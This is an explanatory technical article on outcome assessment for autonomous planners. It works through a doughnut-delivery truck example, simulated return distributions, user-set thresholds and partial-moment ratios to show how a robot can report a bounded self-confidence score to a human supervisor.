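# Outcome Assessment: Turning a Planner's Predicted Returns into a Statement of Self-Confidence

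## What outcome assessment is and where it came from

Outcome assessment is a way for an autonomous planner to estimate, before a task begins, how well its plan is likely to meet a standard that a person has set. An autonomous planner is a program that chooses actions for a robot or vehicle. It simulates the plan many times, compares the results with the worst result the person would accept, and summarizes the comparison as a number between -1 and 1. Engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder developed the method as part of their work on machine self-confidence, their term for computed estimates of how well a machine will do a given task.

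### The delivery truck

The running example comes from *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). A driverless truck has to deliver doughnuts across a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. Sensors along the roads give readings of the gang's position, but the gang can take many paths. Some routes let the truck locate the gang before heading for the destination, but they take longer. Others are quick but leave the gang's position uncertain, which raises the risk of capture.

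A human supervisor oversees the run but does not know the truck's software in detail and cannot steer the truck. The supervisor's one decision before the start is whether to approve or cancel the delivery.

For a planner to work on this problem, somebody has to put the aims into numbers. Israelsen and colleagues use these:

- -100 for each time step in which the truck is neither caught nor at the goal
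- -1000 if the truck and the gang are in the same place
- +1000 if the truck reaches the goal uncaught

They chose the values arbitrarily, for illustration. Other values would produce a more cautious or a more reckless truck.

### States, policies and returns

A problem in this form is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are the possible situations, here the joint positions of truck and gang. The actions are the five moves. The transition model, P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The process is "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the truck got there. The reward function, r(s, a), gives the numbers in the list above.

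Israelsen and colleagues assume that the truck always knows where the gang is, as it would if accurate sensors covered every road. With patchy sensors, the planner would have to reason from probabilities about the gang's position, which is a harder, partially observable problem.

A policy, π(s), is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A solver is an algorithm that takes in the MDP and produces a policy. Value iteration, a classic solver, finds the best policy by updating its estimates over all states and actions until they stop changing. This takes too long in large problems, so engineers use approximate solvers such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only states that the agent can reach from its current state.

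The return, Z, is the total reward from one execution of the task: Z = R_0 + R_1 + … + R_T. If the truck spends four steps on the road and then arrives, the return is -400 + 1000 = 600. If it is captured after those four steps and the run ends there, the return is -1400. Even a successful delivery can have a negative return, such as -200 when the truck arrives after twelve steps on the road.

Solvers usually maximize a discounted return. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that early rewards count for more than late ones. At γ = 0.9, the four-step delivery is worth about 312 instead of 600. The value function is the average discounted return from a given state under a given policy, V(s) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …], and an optimal policy makes this average as large as possible. For outcome assessment in the truck example,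 however, Israelsen and colleagues use the undiscounted return.

### The question it answers

Israelsen and colleagues object to using the value function, V, as a planner's only self-assessment. Under that approach, a supervisor could set a minimum value for every state and count the planner as competent if V meets it. The most important of their several objections is that V is an average.

Two policies for the truck can have the same average return before discounting but different chances of losing the cargo. One follows a slow, safe road and always arrives after ten steps, for a return of exactly 0. The other takes a short cut. In seven runs out of ten it arrives after four steps, with a return of 600, and in the other three it runs into the gang after four steps and loses the cargo, with a return of -1400. Its average return is also 0. A supervisor deciding whether to send the truck would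 want to know which policy it would follow.

The other objections are more practical. Setting a minimum for every state takes a lot of work, and the truck will hardly ever visit many of them. The numbers are also partly arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles V without changing how the truck should drive, so a value of 300 means nothing to a supervisor who does not know how the designer set the rewards.

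Outcome assessment therefore measures how favourable the likely results of a given policy are by the user's standard, under a given model of the task. The user sets that standard separately from the rewards the solver used, and can change it without solving the problem again. An optimal policy may well score badly. If the gang blocks the only road to the destination, even the best possible driving ends in capture. A low score is then correct because it reflects the difficulty of the task, and a better solver would not raise it.

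The calculation has three steps:

1. Simulate. The planner executes its policy in its own model, drawing each next state at random from the transition probabilities, and records the return. One such simulated execution is a rollout. Many of them together approximate the predicted return distribution, the probabilities that the model attaches to the possible returns.
2. Compare. The user names the lowest acceptable return, the acceptability threshold, and each simulated return falls some distance above or below it.
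3. Summarize. The planner divides the average excess above the threshold by the average shortfall below it and maps the ratio onto the scale from -1 to 1.

Israelsen and colleagues write that any summary used in the third step should ideally be congruent with the value function, meaning that for a fixed task and standard, one policy gets a higher summary than another exactly when it has the higher value. This condition makes more sense as a rough check that the score generally rises with the planner's objective than as a strict requirement. A score that fell whenever the planner improved would be useless, but a summary that ranked policies exactly as V does could never separate the slow truck from the gambling one, and separating them was the reason for looking beyond V.

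### From expert judgement to a computed score

At first, people assigned machine self-confidence by hand. Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes published *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in 2015. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) describes their proposal as having human experts evaluate particular capabilities of a system and encode where and when each might break down. This is a lot of work because, as Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) point out in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, experts have to supply a value in advance for every scenario the machine could meet. For the truck, experts would have to make new judgements for each new road map or starting position for the gang.

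Others were already trying to automate the job. Kuter and Miller, also in 2015, proposed a method for planners that break a task into a hierarchy of subtasks. It searches for contingencies that would make the plan fail, then tests whether the planner could repair it. Israelsen and colleagues thought this method depended too much on fixed knowledge bases, which confined it to well-understood tasks and environments. They defined self-confidence more broadly, as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its goals after allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution.

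The computed outcome score dates from 2016, when Aitken, Ahmed, Lawrence, Argrow and Frew presented *Assurances and machine self-confidence for enhanced trust in autonomous systems* at a robotics workshop on social trust. The paper set out a framework, now called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, with five factors: outcome assessment, interpretation of the user's intent, model validity, solver quality and past experience. The outcome score assumes that the planner's objectives match the user's intent, that its model describes the task, and that its solver performs adequately.

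Aitken and colleagues started from an MDP with an optimal policy and compared the simulated total reward with a user-specified minimum. No expert had to judge the individual scenario, because solving the task had already produced the model and policy needed for the simulation. Israelsen and Ahmed describe the comparison in two ways that are not quite equivalent: how much probability lies on each side of the minimum, and how far the returns exceed or fall short of it on average. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* uses the second by default and keeps the first mainly for tasks that either succeed or fail.

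The ratio came from finance. Israelsen and Ahmed trace it to a 2006 technical report by Kong at Uppsala University on measuring the performance of investment portfolios. An investor with a target return has much the same problem as the dispatch supervisor. The mean and variance of the possible results combine gains and losses, and they may not show a long tail on one side.

Israelsen and colleagues also consider a rival to the finance ratio based on cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's psychological account of how people judge uncertain results. In this theory, people measure results as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and they overestimate the chances of extreme results. A score built this way ought to match a supervisor's own sense of risk. But it needs one curve for how the user values gains and losses and another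 for how the user distorts probabilities, and both are hard to establish for an individual. The finance ratio also uses a reference point and separates gains from losses, but it doesn't need either curve. However, its default form doesn't include loss aversion, so a shortfall of 100 carries the same weight as an excess of 100. Many supervisors would probably dispute that weighting if their own cargo were at stake.

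### The later papers

In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues turned mainly to measuring solver quality. Their test problem was a forerunner of the doughnut truck problem. In it, an unmanned ground vehicle leads a convoy protecting an important passenger through a road network while a hostile pursuer hunts it. The rewards were +1000 for escape, -1000 for capture and -1 per time step, so an escape after a hundred steps returned 900. The doughnut truck problem has almost the same story, but each step is worth -100, so the same journey would return -9000.

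*Machine Self-confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) used a truck instead of the earlier convoy, and Israelsen and Ahmed credit it for their truck examples. Israelsen's doctoral thesis of the same year tested the scores with people. According to Israelsen and Ahmed's summary, 255 paid online participants each faced 40 simulated delivery tasks and decided only whether to send the truck. Different groups saw reports of outcome assessment, of solver quality, of both or of neither, with the numerical scores converted into words. Having either or both reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total delivery score, a weaker positive effect on the trust they reported, and a negligible effect on decision time. This is good evidence that non-experts can act on such a score, but much weaker evidence that a real robot's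 score would be right, because the deliveries were simulated and the research up to then had assumed a model that describes the task perfectly.

According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Solving AI's overconfidence problem* (2020), the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency then funded a wider $3.9 million project on "competency-aware machine learning", meaning systems that can report to a user whether they will succeed at a task, and why. The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory led the project, the University of Texas at Austin was another partner, and Ahmed ran Colorado's share.

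In earlier work, a designer wrote the truck's transition model by hand. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved to a surveillance drone whose planner used a transition model learned by a neural network. More kinds of machines could use the method with a learned model, but it is much harder to assume that such a model is sound. A related extension, generalized outcome assessment, replaces reward with ranked classes of outcomes, so a user can set a standard without knowing the reward scale. Conlon (2025) continued the work on uncrewed aircraft and argued that such self-assessment can help operators match their trust to what the aircraft can do.

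*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* is still the fullest statement of the method. The journal version (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in December 2025, nearly ten years after the workshop paper, and Aitken is one of its six authors. It works out two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality, in computational detail and discusses the other three as open problems.

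## The two inputs: predicted returns and an acceptable threshold

The planner's model of the task produces the predicted return distribution, and whoever is judging the plan sets the acceptability threshold. An error in either input carries through to the outcome score, and the later arithmetic cannot remove it.

### Simulating the policy

For the doughnut truck, the simulation runs as follows:

1. Put the truck and the gang at their starting positions and set the running total to zero.
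2. Find the action that the policy assigns to the current state.
3. Draw the next state at random, using the probabilities in the transition model.
4. Add the reward for that step to the total.
5. Return to step 2 until the truck arrives, the gang catches it, or the run reaches a step limit, T_max.
6. Record the total as one return, then start again until there are N returns.

Israelsen and colleagues say the running time is proportional to N × T_max, the number of rollouts times the maximum number of steps per rollout. With 10,000 rollouts of at most 50 steps, the planner simulates at most 500,000 steps. This takes little computation if the policy is a finished table, as it is after value iteration.

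Rolling out Monte Carlo tree search takes much more computation, because it picks each action by running a new batch of simulations from the current state. Israelsen and colleagues used batches of 100 or 1,000 simulations in their solver experiments. At those sizes, the same 500,000 steps would need 50 million or 500 million inner simulations.

The required N depends on how much the returns vary between rollouts. If about 30% of rollouts end in capture, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.3 × 0.7 / N), which is 1.4 percentage points at 1,000 rollouts and 0.5 at 10,000. Estimating the probability of very rare failures takes far more rollouts. An operator who wants updated scores during the drive can save time by repeating the simulation only after the gang makes a move that was very unlikely under the model. Israelsen and colleagues also mention work by McGinley, who reused earlier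 simulated trajectories and added to them.

### Learned models of the task

Predicting returns by simulation requires a transition model, which is hard to write by hand for many real machines. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) instead trained a neural network, a recurrent variational autoencoder, to serve as the model. It generates a possible next state from the history so far, the next action and a few random numbers. Repeating this to the end of the task gives one rollout, and new random numbers give a different one. They trained the network on recordings of random actions so that it would work with any policy. In use, it receives only one real observation, the starting state, and simulates everything after that.

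Acharya and colleagues compared the autoencoder with two simpler networks. One predicts a single next state and allows for no randomness. The other predicts a bell curve around the next state but has no memory of earlier steps. One of the test tasks was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart while noise disturbed the controls. They measured the forecasts of success with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The autoencoder scored 0.175, the bell-curve network 0.313 and the single-prediction network 0.485. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so both simpler networks did worse on this task than a constant forecast that uses no model.

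Each rollout records the whole trajectory, so one batch is enough to estimate the probabilities of several outcomes. In another task, a jointed arm pushes a ball to a target. From 100 simulated runs, Acharya and colleagues estimated, for example, an 83% chance that the ball arrives within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that its speed exceeds 0.8 metres per second. Sampling alone gives these estimates standard errors of about 4 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

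Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of returns without any rollouts at the time of use. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos set out its modern form in 2017. Their learner estimates the whole distribution of returns from each state and action, where an ordinary learner estimates only the average. It uses the rule Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′), in which the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. After training, the network immediately gives a histogram of returns for any state.

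For outcome assessment, the histogram is less flexible than a set of rollouts because it holds only returns, so it can't be used to look up the arrival time or top speed. Its returns are also discounted, which makes it harder to set a threshold. At γ = 0.9, a truck that arrives after six steps has a discounted return of about 63 and one that arrives after seven has about -43, so a threshold of 0 corresponds to arriving within six steps, compared with ten without discounting.

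### Chance and model uncertainty

All the rollouts from one model share that model's mistakes. Suppose the gang turns towards the truck at 30% of junctions in the planner's model, but the real figure is 60%. Running ten times as many rollouts would estimate the model's distribution of returns more precisely, but it would not correct this error.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, use the standard names for the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more training data can't remove, such as the effect of a wet road on a vehicle's journey time. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the model, which more data can reduce. They say the 2022 network covered only aleatoric uncertainty.

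The difference can matter to a supervisor even when the overall forecast is the same. A planner might have one model in which the chance of capture is 30%, or three equally plausible models in which it is 10%, 30% and 50%. Pooling the rollouts from the three also gives 30%, so the forecasts for a single delivery agree. Over a hundred deliveries, the single model predicts about 30 losses, while the three models predict about 10, 30 or 50, depending on which is correct. Computing a score under each model and reporting the range would probably be more useful than pooling the rollouts and reporting one number.

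In the 2023 paper, Acharya and colleagues separate the two kinds as follows. They train several recurrent networks on the same recordings and treat the disagreement among their forecasts as epistemic uncertainty. Write y for the observed trajectory, ŷ_m for the forecast of network m and ȳ for the average forecast. Then:

- total error = y - ȳ
- epistemic part = ŷ_m - ȳ
- aleatoric part = total error - epistemic part = y - ŷ_m

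They pick networks at random, compute the residual y - ŷ_m between each recording y and the chosen network's prediction ŷ_m, and train a generative model on these residuals. Each new forecast is one network's predicted trajectory plus a residual sampled from the generative model.

This is meant to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If a generative model learns directly from scarce data, some of the uncertainty from the lack of data ends up in its estimate of chance, and adding the networks' disagreement counts that uncertainty again. Acharya and colleagues tested the method on the ball-pushing task and a drone task, with low and high epistemic uncertainty. Of the three models they compared, theirs produced forecasts statistically closest to the observed trajectories.

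An ensemble of networks can reveal uncertainty only where its members disagree. If all the recordings were made before the gang bought faster motorcycles, the networks may well agree on a wrong prediction. Israelsen and colleagues concede that, more generally, an agent can at best detect only what its designers built it to look for.

### A yardstick apart from the planner's own

Even a perfect return distribution doesn't determine what counts as good enough. The planner's value function, V, already measures good and bad and would be convenient to reuse, but it relies on averages, its scale is arbitrary, and someone would have to set a minimum for every state. Israelsen and colleagues also raise two further objections to V.

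V combines gains and losses into a single number, and the two can't be recovered from it. Measured from 0, the short cut in the earlier example brings an average of 420 in gains (0.7 × 600) and 420 in losses (0.3 × 1400), but V (here without discounting) is only the difference, 0. The safe road also has a V of 0, with no gains or losses at all. A supervisor who would accept small losses but not large ones cannot express that as a minimum for V.

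The other complaint is about where the rewards come from. Israelsen and colleagues describe them as tuning knobs that a designer adjusts until the machine behaves acceptably. The truck's penalty of -100 per step may produce sensible driving and still be a poor estimate of what a delay costs the bakery. The designer also has to choose rewards and a value function that a solver can handle in reasonable time, a constraint that doesn't apply to someone who is only grading a finished policy.

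They therefore grade the policy with a separate function, which they call a meta-utility. It takes the outcomes the policy produces, O, and the outcomes the evaluator wants, O^des, and outputs a grade, M(O, O^des). The solver uses V, not M, to find the policy, so M need not be a good objective for a solver. The finance ratio, for example, is awkward to optimize but easy to calculate from the returns of an existing policy.

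Israelsen and colleagues want M to be congruent with V and also to match how people compare uncertain results. The second aim counts against setting M equal to V.

In the truck example, though, M is only partly separate from V. It is a new function, but it is computed from the undiscounted sum of the same rewards. If the reward function doesn't account for crushed doughnuts, the grade won't either. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a planner that exploits a loophole in its reward function may also get a good grade if the standard is based only on rewards.

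### Why a reference point

The threshold plays the part of the reference point in cumulative prospect theory. Israelsen and colleagues write the theory as a candidate for M:

M = ∫ v(z) d[w(F(z))] for z below l, plus ∫ v(z) d[-w(1 - F(z))] for z above g

Here F(z) is the probability of a return of z or less. The function v converts a return into a felt gain or loss, and w distorts the probabilities as people tend to. The first integral adds up the losses below the bound l, and the second adds up the gains above the bound g. Accounts of the theory usually set both bounds to 0.

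The truck example shows how much a supervisor's choice depends on the reference point. With a reference point of 0, a supervisor who counts every loss double and does not distort probabilities values the short cut at 0.7 × 600 - 2 × 0.3 × 1400 = -420 and the safe road at 0. This supervisor takes the safe road, although the two roads have the same average return.

Now suppose the truck has had a return of 600 every day for a month, and the supervisor has come to expect it. Measured from 600, the safe road is a certain loss of 600, which counts as -1200. The short cut has a 30% chance of a loss of 2000, which also counts as -1200 on average. The supervisor no longer prefers the safe road, because neither route can return more than 600, so doubling the losses scales both routes equally and only their average returns matter.

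Israelsen and colleagues kept the reference point and dropped v and w, so a single number, the threshold z*, represents everything the user wants.

### A threshold of zero for the truck

If a truck receives +1000 for arriving and -100 for each step on the road, its return for arriving after n steps is 1000 - 100n, which is at least 0 when n is 10 or less. A captured truck has a return of -1000 or lower, so a threshold of 0 requires the truck to arrive within ten steps. In the 2018 convoy problem of Israelsen and colleagues, where the penalty is only 1 per step, the same threshold would allow a thousand steps.

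A threshold on the return can stand for a deadline like this only if it is high enough that every capture falls short of it. A threshold of -500 meets this condition and gives the truck 15 steps to arrive. A threshold of -1200 gives the truck 22 steps, but a capture within the first two steps would also meet the threshold, assuming that the run ends there, and no supervisor would want that.

Because of the step penalty, a truck that evades the gang for 30 steps without arriving has a worse return (-3000) than one caught after two steps (-1200). Israelsen and colleagues note that the penalty encourages riskier driving, and that a score based on this return measures the truck's ability to reach the goal quickly. The score leaves out much of the truck's skill at evasion.

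Value iteration was used to find an optimal policy for a typical road network, and the policy was run 10,000 times from the same starting conditions. The histogram of returns had two peaks, one for runs in which the truck reached its goal and one for runs in which the gang caught it. Captures were slightly more common, and with a threshold of 0 the score was negative. Because the policy was optimal, the negative score was attributed to the difficulty of the road network and the starting positions.

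The score would have been negative even if the truck had succeeded slightly more often than it failed. A delivery can exceed the threshold by at most 900, when the truck arrives after one step, but every capture falls short by at least 1000. If deliveries and captures both take about four steps, the average excess matches the average shortfall only when 70% of runs succeed. That figure follows from the sizes of the rewards, and the supervisor may not have had it in mind when choosing a threshold of 0.

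Israelsen and colleagues then kept the rewards and the threshold fixed and changed the map, with 1,000 rollouts of an optimal policy on each of three road networks:

- On the hardest map, the truck cannot reach the goal without capture. All the returns are below 0, so the score is -1.
- On the middle map, escape is possible, but there are few paths to the goal and success depends on the gang moving favourably. The score is higher but still shows a serious lack of confidence.
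- The easiest map has several escape routes and several paths to the goal, and the score rises a good deal further.

According to Israelsen and Ahmed, the score changes sign between the middle map and the easiest one. The maps fall in the expected order, which shows that the score responds to map difficulty when nothing else changes. The test is modest, because the maps differ so much that almost any sensible summary of the returns would rank them this way.

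### Who sets the threshold, and whether one is enough

Israelsen and colleagues leave the choice of threshold open. The evaluator in their framework can be a user, a designer, separate monitoring software or the agent itself. For the truck, they suggest the dispatch operator, the bakery's owner, a systems engineer or a city official. The standard may come from an individual, a company policy, a design specification or a legal or professional body.

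The bakery owner may care about the delivery time and the share of damaged doughnuts, while the city official may care about police tickets and complaints. No single threshold on the return covers all of these measures. Israelsen and colleagues suggest computing a separate score for each measure and reporting the scores side by side.

They also rely on the standard coming from outside the agent, which keeps it from shifting. Letting the agent choose its own threshold is therefore risky, even if it can safely apply one that somebody else has chosen. They admit that ensuring human evaluators know enough to set standards well and without bias could be a major undertaking. The truck example shows why: to choose -500 over -1200 sensibly, a dispatcher has to know the step penalty and the capture penalty, which are details the method is supposed to spare them.

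The framework also allows two thresholds, a minimum acceptable gain, g, and a maximum acceptable loss, l. Returns between them count neither for nor against the truck. With g = 0 and l = -1000, arriving in under ten steps counts for the truck, being captured counts against it, and arriving after 10 to 20 steps is neutral. A reasonable dispatcher would probably judge lateness in a similar way.

But the second threshold also changes how much a capture counts. A capture after four steps returns -1400, which is 1400 below 0 but only 400 below -1000. For the truck that takes the short cut, the average excess stays at 420 while the average shortfall drops from 420 to 120. The ratio of excess to shortfall therefore rises from 1 to 3.5, although the chance of capture is still 30%. Israelsen and colleagues use a single threshold for simplicity. A single threshold also prevents anyone from improving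 a score by widening the neutral band.

An evaluator can compute the score at many thresholds and plot the results. Israelsen and colleagues call this a confidence profile. They cite the 2022 paper by Acharya and colleagues as an example, but that paper contains histograms and probabilities read from them, not a plot of a score against a threshold. The table gives part of a profile for the two trucks with equal average returns. Each score is the average excess minus the average shortfall, divided by their sum.

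| Threshold | Deadline it implies | Safe road | Short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| -900 | 19 steps | 1 | 0.75 |
| -100 | 11 steps | 1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 9 steps | -1 | -0.13 |
| 500 | 5 steps | -1 | -0.78 |

The safe truck always takes exactly 10 steps, so its score drops from 1 to -1 when the deadline moves from 11 steps to 9. The other truck's score declines gradually. If the deadline were 11 steps, the single score would show a supervisor full confidence in the safe road, but only the profile would show that the margin is one step. The profile also lets people with different standards use the same rollouts, since changing the threshold requires no new simulation. However, a curve takes longer to read than a number, and the method exists largely to give non-experts something they can take in quickly.

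### A bad plan on an easy map

The policy was optimal in all three map examples, so a low score could only mean a hard task. Real planners often run out of time before they find the best policy. Israelsen and colleagues went back to the easiest map and simulated a policy from a solver that had not converged. Every return was below 0, and the score was -1, the same as on the map where capture is unavoidable.

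This forecast was correct, since a truck with that policy would have failed. But the supervisor should cancel the delivery on the hardest map and let the solver finish on the easiest. The supervisor can't tell from the number -1 which situation applies.

Running the solver a little longer and scoring again may not resolve the question either. On a network of 45 junctions, Israelsen and colleagues compared tree searches of different depths with a trusted search that looked 25 steps ahead, using a solver-quality scale on which 1 means performance equal to the trusted search. A search that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83. Searches that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead scored lower, possibly because they looked far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate and collect step penalties. Someone who deepened the search from 1 step to 10 and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the map was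 hopeless.

Israelsen and colleagues recommend reporting solver quality together with the outcome score. If the solver-quality result is poor, a low outcome score may be weak evidence about the map, but a low outcome score is no reason to doubt the solver-quality result.

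## Partial moments, their ratio and the bounded score

The planner calculates the outcome score from its simulated returns and a threshold set by the user. It measures how far each return lies from the threshold, raises that distance to a chosen power, and averages the results separately for returns above and below the threshold.

These averages are the partial moments. For a threshold z*, a return density f(z) and an order α of 0 or more:

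UPM_α = ∫ (z - z*)^α f(z) dz, over returns from z* upwards

LPM_α = ∫ (z* - z)^α f(z) dz, over returns below z*

With N rollouts, sums replace the integrals. Each sum covers only the returns on one side of the threshold, but the planner divides both sums by all N rollouts. The short cut returns 600 in 70% of runs and -1400 in the rest, so its average excess over a threshold of 0 is only 420.

The order determines how much the size of a margin matters:

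- At order 0, every margin counts as 1. UPM is the probability of meeting the threshold and LPM the probability of missing it. A return exactly at z* belongs with the successes, since z* is the lowest acceptable return.
- At order 1, UPM is the average excess and LPM the average shortfall, both in units of reward.
- At order 2, the margins are squared, so a shortfall twice as large counts four times as much. The results are the upper and lower semivariances around the threshold.

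With a threshold of 0, the choice of order changes the sign of the short cut's score. The last column is (UPM - LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

| Order | UPM | LPM | UPM / LPM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 420 | 420 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 252,000 | 588,000 | 0.43 | -0.4 |

Israelsen and colleagues use order 1 because people readily understand average gains and losses. They consider order 0 too coarse for most tasks because it ignores how large the gains and losses are, and they expect non-technical users to find orders of 2 and above hard to understand. These reasons concern communication, so a supervisor who fears a large loss could still reasonably want order 2.

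### The finance behind the ratio

Partial moments come from the study of investment risk. Variance, the usual measure, treats an unexpectedly large gain as just as risky as an equally large loss. In 1959 Harry Markowitz, who had built portfolio theory on variance, suggested using semivariance, which counts only deviations on the bad side. Vijay Bawa (1975) and Peter Fishburn (1977) generalized semivariance to lower partial moments of other orders, and Fishburn measured them from a fixed target.

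In Fishburn's model, the order of the LPM represents an attitude to risk below the target. At order 1, a certain shortfall of 700 and an even chance of a 1400 shortfall or none both have an LPM of 700. At order 2, the certain shortfall has an LPM of 490,000 and the gamble 980,000, so the gamble counts as riskier. At order ½, the values are about 26.5 and 18.7, so the gamble counts as safer. Orders above 1 therefore suit people who avoid gambling with losses, while orders below 1 suit people who would take the chance.

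Above the threshold the effect is the opposite. An order-2 UPM is higher for an even chance of a 1400 excess than for a certain excess of 700, so order 2 on both sides combines caution about losses with a taste for long shots. Simone Farinelli and Luisa Tibiletti proposed a ratio that allows a different order on each side:

(UPM_p)^(1/p) / (LPM_q)^(1/q)

With p = 1 and q = 2, the short cut has a ratio of 420 / √588,000, or about 0.55. This version penalizes large losses without also rewarding long shots.

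Israelsen and colleagues note that unequal orders would include typical utilities from cumulative prospect theory as special cases. They keep the orders equal because a ratio of rewards to squared rewards, for example, has mixed units. Farinelli and Tibiletti's version avoids that problem by taking roots, so simplicity is probably the better argument for equal orders. The plain UPM/LPM form comes from portfolio research by David Nawrocki with Denisa Cumova and Fred Viole, among others.

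Antonio Bernardo and Olivier Ledoit introduced the order-1 ratio in 2000 as the gain-loss ratio. According to *The best gain-loss ratio is a poor performance measure* (Biagini and Pınar, 2012), Bernardo and Ledoit wanted an alternative to the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average excess return by its standard deviation. The Sharpe ratio can fall when results improve. Suppose a truck arrives after nine steps in half its runs and after eight in the rest, for returns of 100 and 200. Measured from 0, its Sharpe ratio is 150 / 50 = 3. If the eight-step runs instead take one step and return 900, the ratio drops to 500 / 400 = 1.25, although no run has got worse. The gain-loss ratio is infinite in both cases, since no return falls below 0.

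### Two ratios called Omega

Israelsen and colleagues call the order-0 ratio, the odds of meeting the threshold, the "Omega ratio". In finance, Omega is the order-1 ratio. The name comes from Keating and Shadwick (2002), in *A Universal Performance Measure*, who define it for returns between a and b and a loss threshold r:

Ω(r) = ∫_r^b [1 - F(x)] dx / ∫_a^r F(x) dx

Here F(x) is the probability of a return of x or less. The formula contains no margins, only probabilities, which may explain the confusion. Integration by parts brings the margins back. For the average excess, use the fact that f is the derivative of F:

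∫_r^b (x - r) f(x) dx = [-(x - r)(1 - F(x))]_r^b + ∫_r^b [1 - F(x)] dx

The bracket is zero at x = r, where x - r = 0, and at x = b, where F = 1. What remains is the numerator of Omega. For the average shortfall:

∫_a^r (r - x) f(x) dx = [(r - x)F(x)]_a^r + ∫_a^r F(x) dx

This bracket is also zero at both ends, because F(a) = 0, and the remaining integral is the denominator. So Ω(z*) = UPM_1 / LPM_1. If the range of returns is infinite, the brackets still vanish as long as the mean is finite.

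Keating and Shadwick derive their formula from a bet. They multiply the average gain among the winning results by the chance of winning, do the same for the losses, and divide one product by the other. This ratio is already exact, because the chance of clearing the threshold times the average margin of the results that clear it is UPM_1. Keating and Shadwick nevertheless treat it as an estimate, and cut the gains and losses into ever smaller units until the sums become the two integrals.

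Keating and Shadwick's introduction may have added to the confusion, because it compares odds before it defines Omega. It describes two assets with normally distributed returns, both with a mean of 7, and an investor who regards anything below 8 as a loss. Asset A has a variance of 1.44 and asset B a variance of 2.25. Keating and Shadwick give the ratios of the likelihood of gain to loss as 0.254 for A and 0.338 for B, while Omega is about 0.12 for A and 0.18 for B. B ranks higher on both measures, but the odds are about twice Omega for each asset.

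The names "odds version" for order 0 and "gain-loss ratio" for order 1 avoid the clash.

### From a ratio to a score

The ratio runs from 0 to infinity and balances at 1, which makes it awkward to read. Israelsen and colleagues convert it with a logistic curve:

I_O = 2 / (1 + e^(-k ln(UPM/LPM))) - 1

Since e^(-k ln R) is R^(-k), multiplying the top and bottom by UPM^k gives a simpler form:

I_O = (UPM^k - LPM^k) / (UPM^k + LPM^k)

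The score is 0 when the partial moments are equal, 1 when nothing falls below the threshold and -1 when nothing rises above it. Swapping gains and losses changes only its sign, so at k = 1 a ratio of 5 gives 2/3 and a ratio of 1/5 gives -2/3.

The positive parameter k sets the steepness of the curve. Near the balance point, the score rises by about k/2 for each unit of the ratio. A ratio of 5 gives a score of 0.38 at k = ½, 0.67 at k = 1 and 0.92 at k = 2. Changing k changes how certain a plan's outcome appears, but never the sign of its score or the ranking of two plans. The rollouts don't determine the right value of k, so scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same one. The usual choice is 1.

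In one test case from Israelsen and colleagues, the return is -5 or 25 with equal chance and the threshold is 0. The average excess is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the average shortfall is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the ratio is 5 and the score is 10 / 15 = 2/3. The agent's chance of exceeding the threshold is ½, but they interpret this score as a prediction that it is "fairly likely" to do so. The score is high because the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

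The odds version does measure the chance of success. If p is the probability of meeting the threshold, UPM_0 = p and LPM_0 = 1 - p, which add up to 1. At k = 1:

I_O = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1

The odds-version score is 2p - 1, where p is the probability of success, and in the test case it is 0. A supervisor who mistook the order-1 score of 2/3 for an odds-version score would infer a success probability of 5/6 instead of 1/2. For tasks that either succeed or fail, 2p - 1 is the probability of success on another scale. The order-1 score equals 2p - 1 if a success exceeds the threshold by as much as a failure falls short of it.

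The order-1 formula is undefined when every return equals the threshold. For example, the safe road always returns 0, so with a threshold of 0 its average excess and average shortfall are both 0, and the score is 0/0. Since a return at the threshold is acceptable by definition, a score of 1 is the sensible convention.

### What the default score has to do with the mean

At order 1 and k = 1, the score has a second form that is easier to interpret. Excess minus shortfall is always Z - z*, whichever side of the threshold the return is on, and excess plus shortfall is the distance |Z - z*|. Taking averages:

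UPM_1 - LPM_1 = E[Z] - z*

UPM_1 + LPM_1 = E|Z - z*|

Dividing the first line by the second gives

I_O = (E[Z] - z*) / E|Z - z*|

The score is the mean return minus the threshold, divided by the average distance of the returns from the threshold. In the test case, the mean is 10 and the average distance is 15, so the score is again 2/3.

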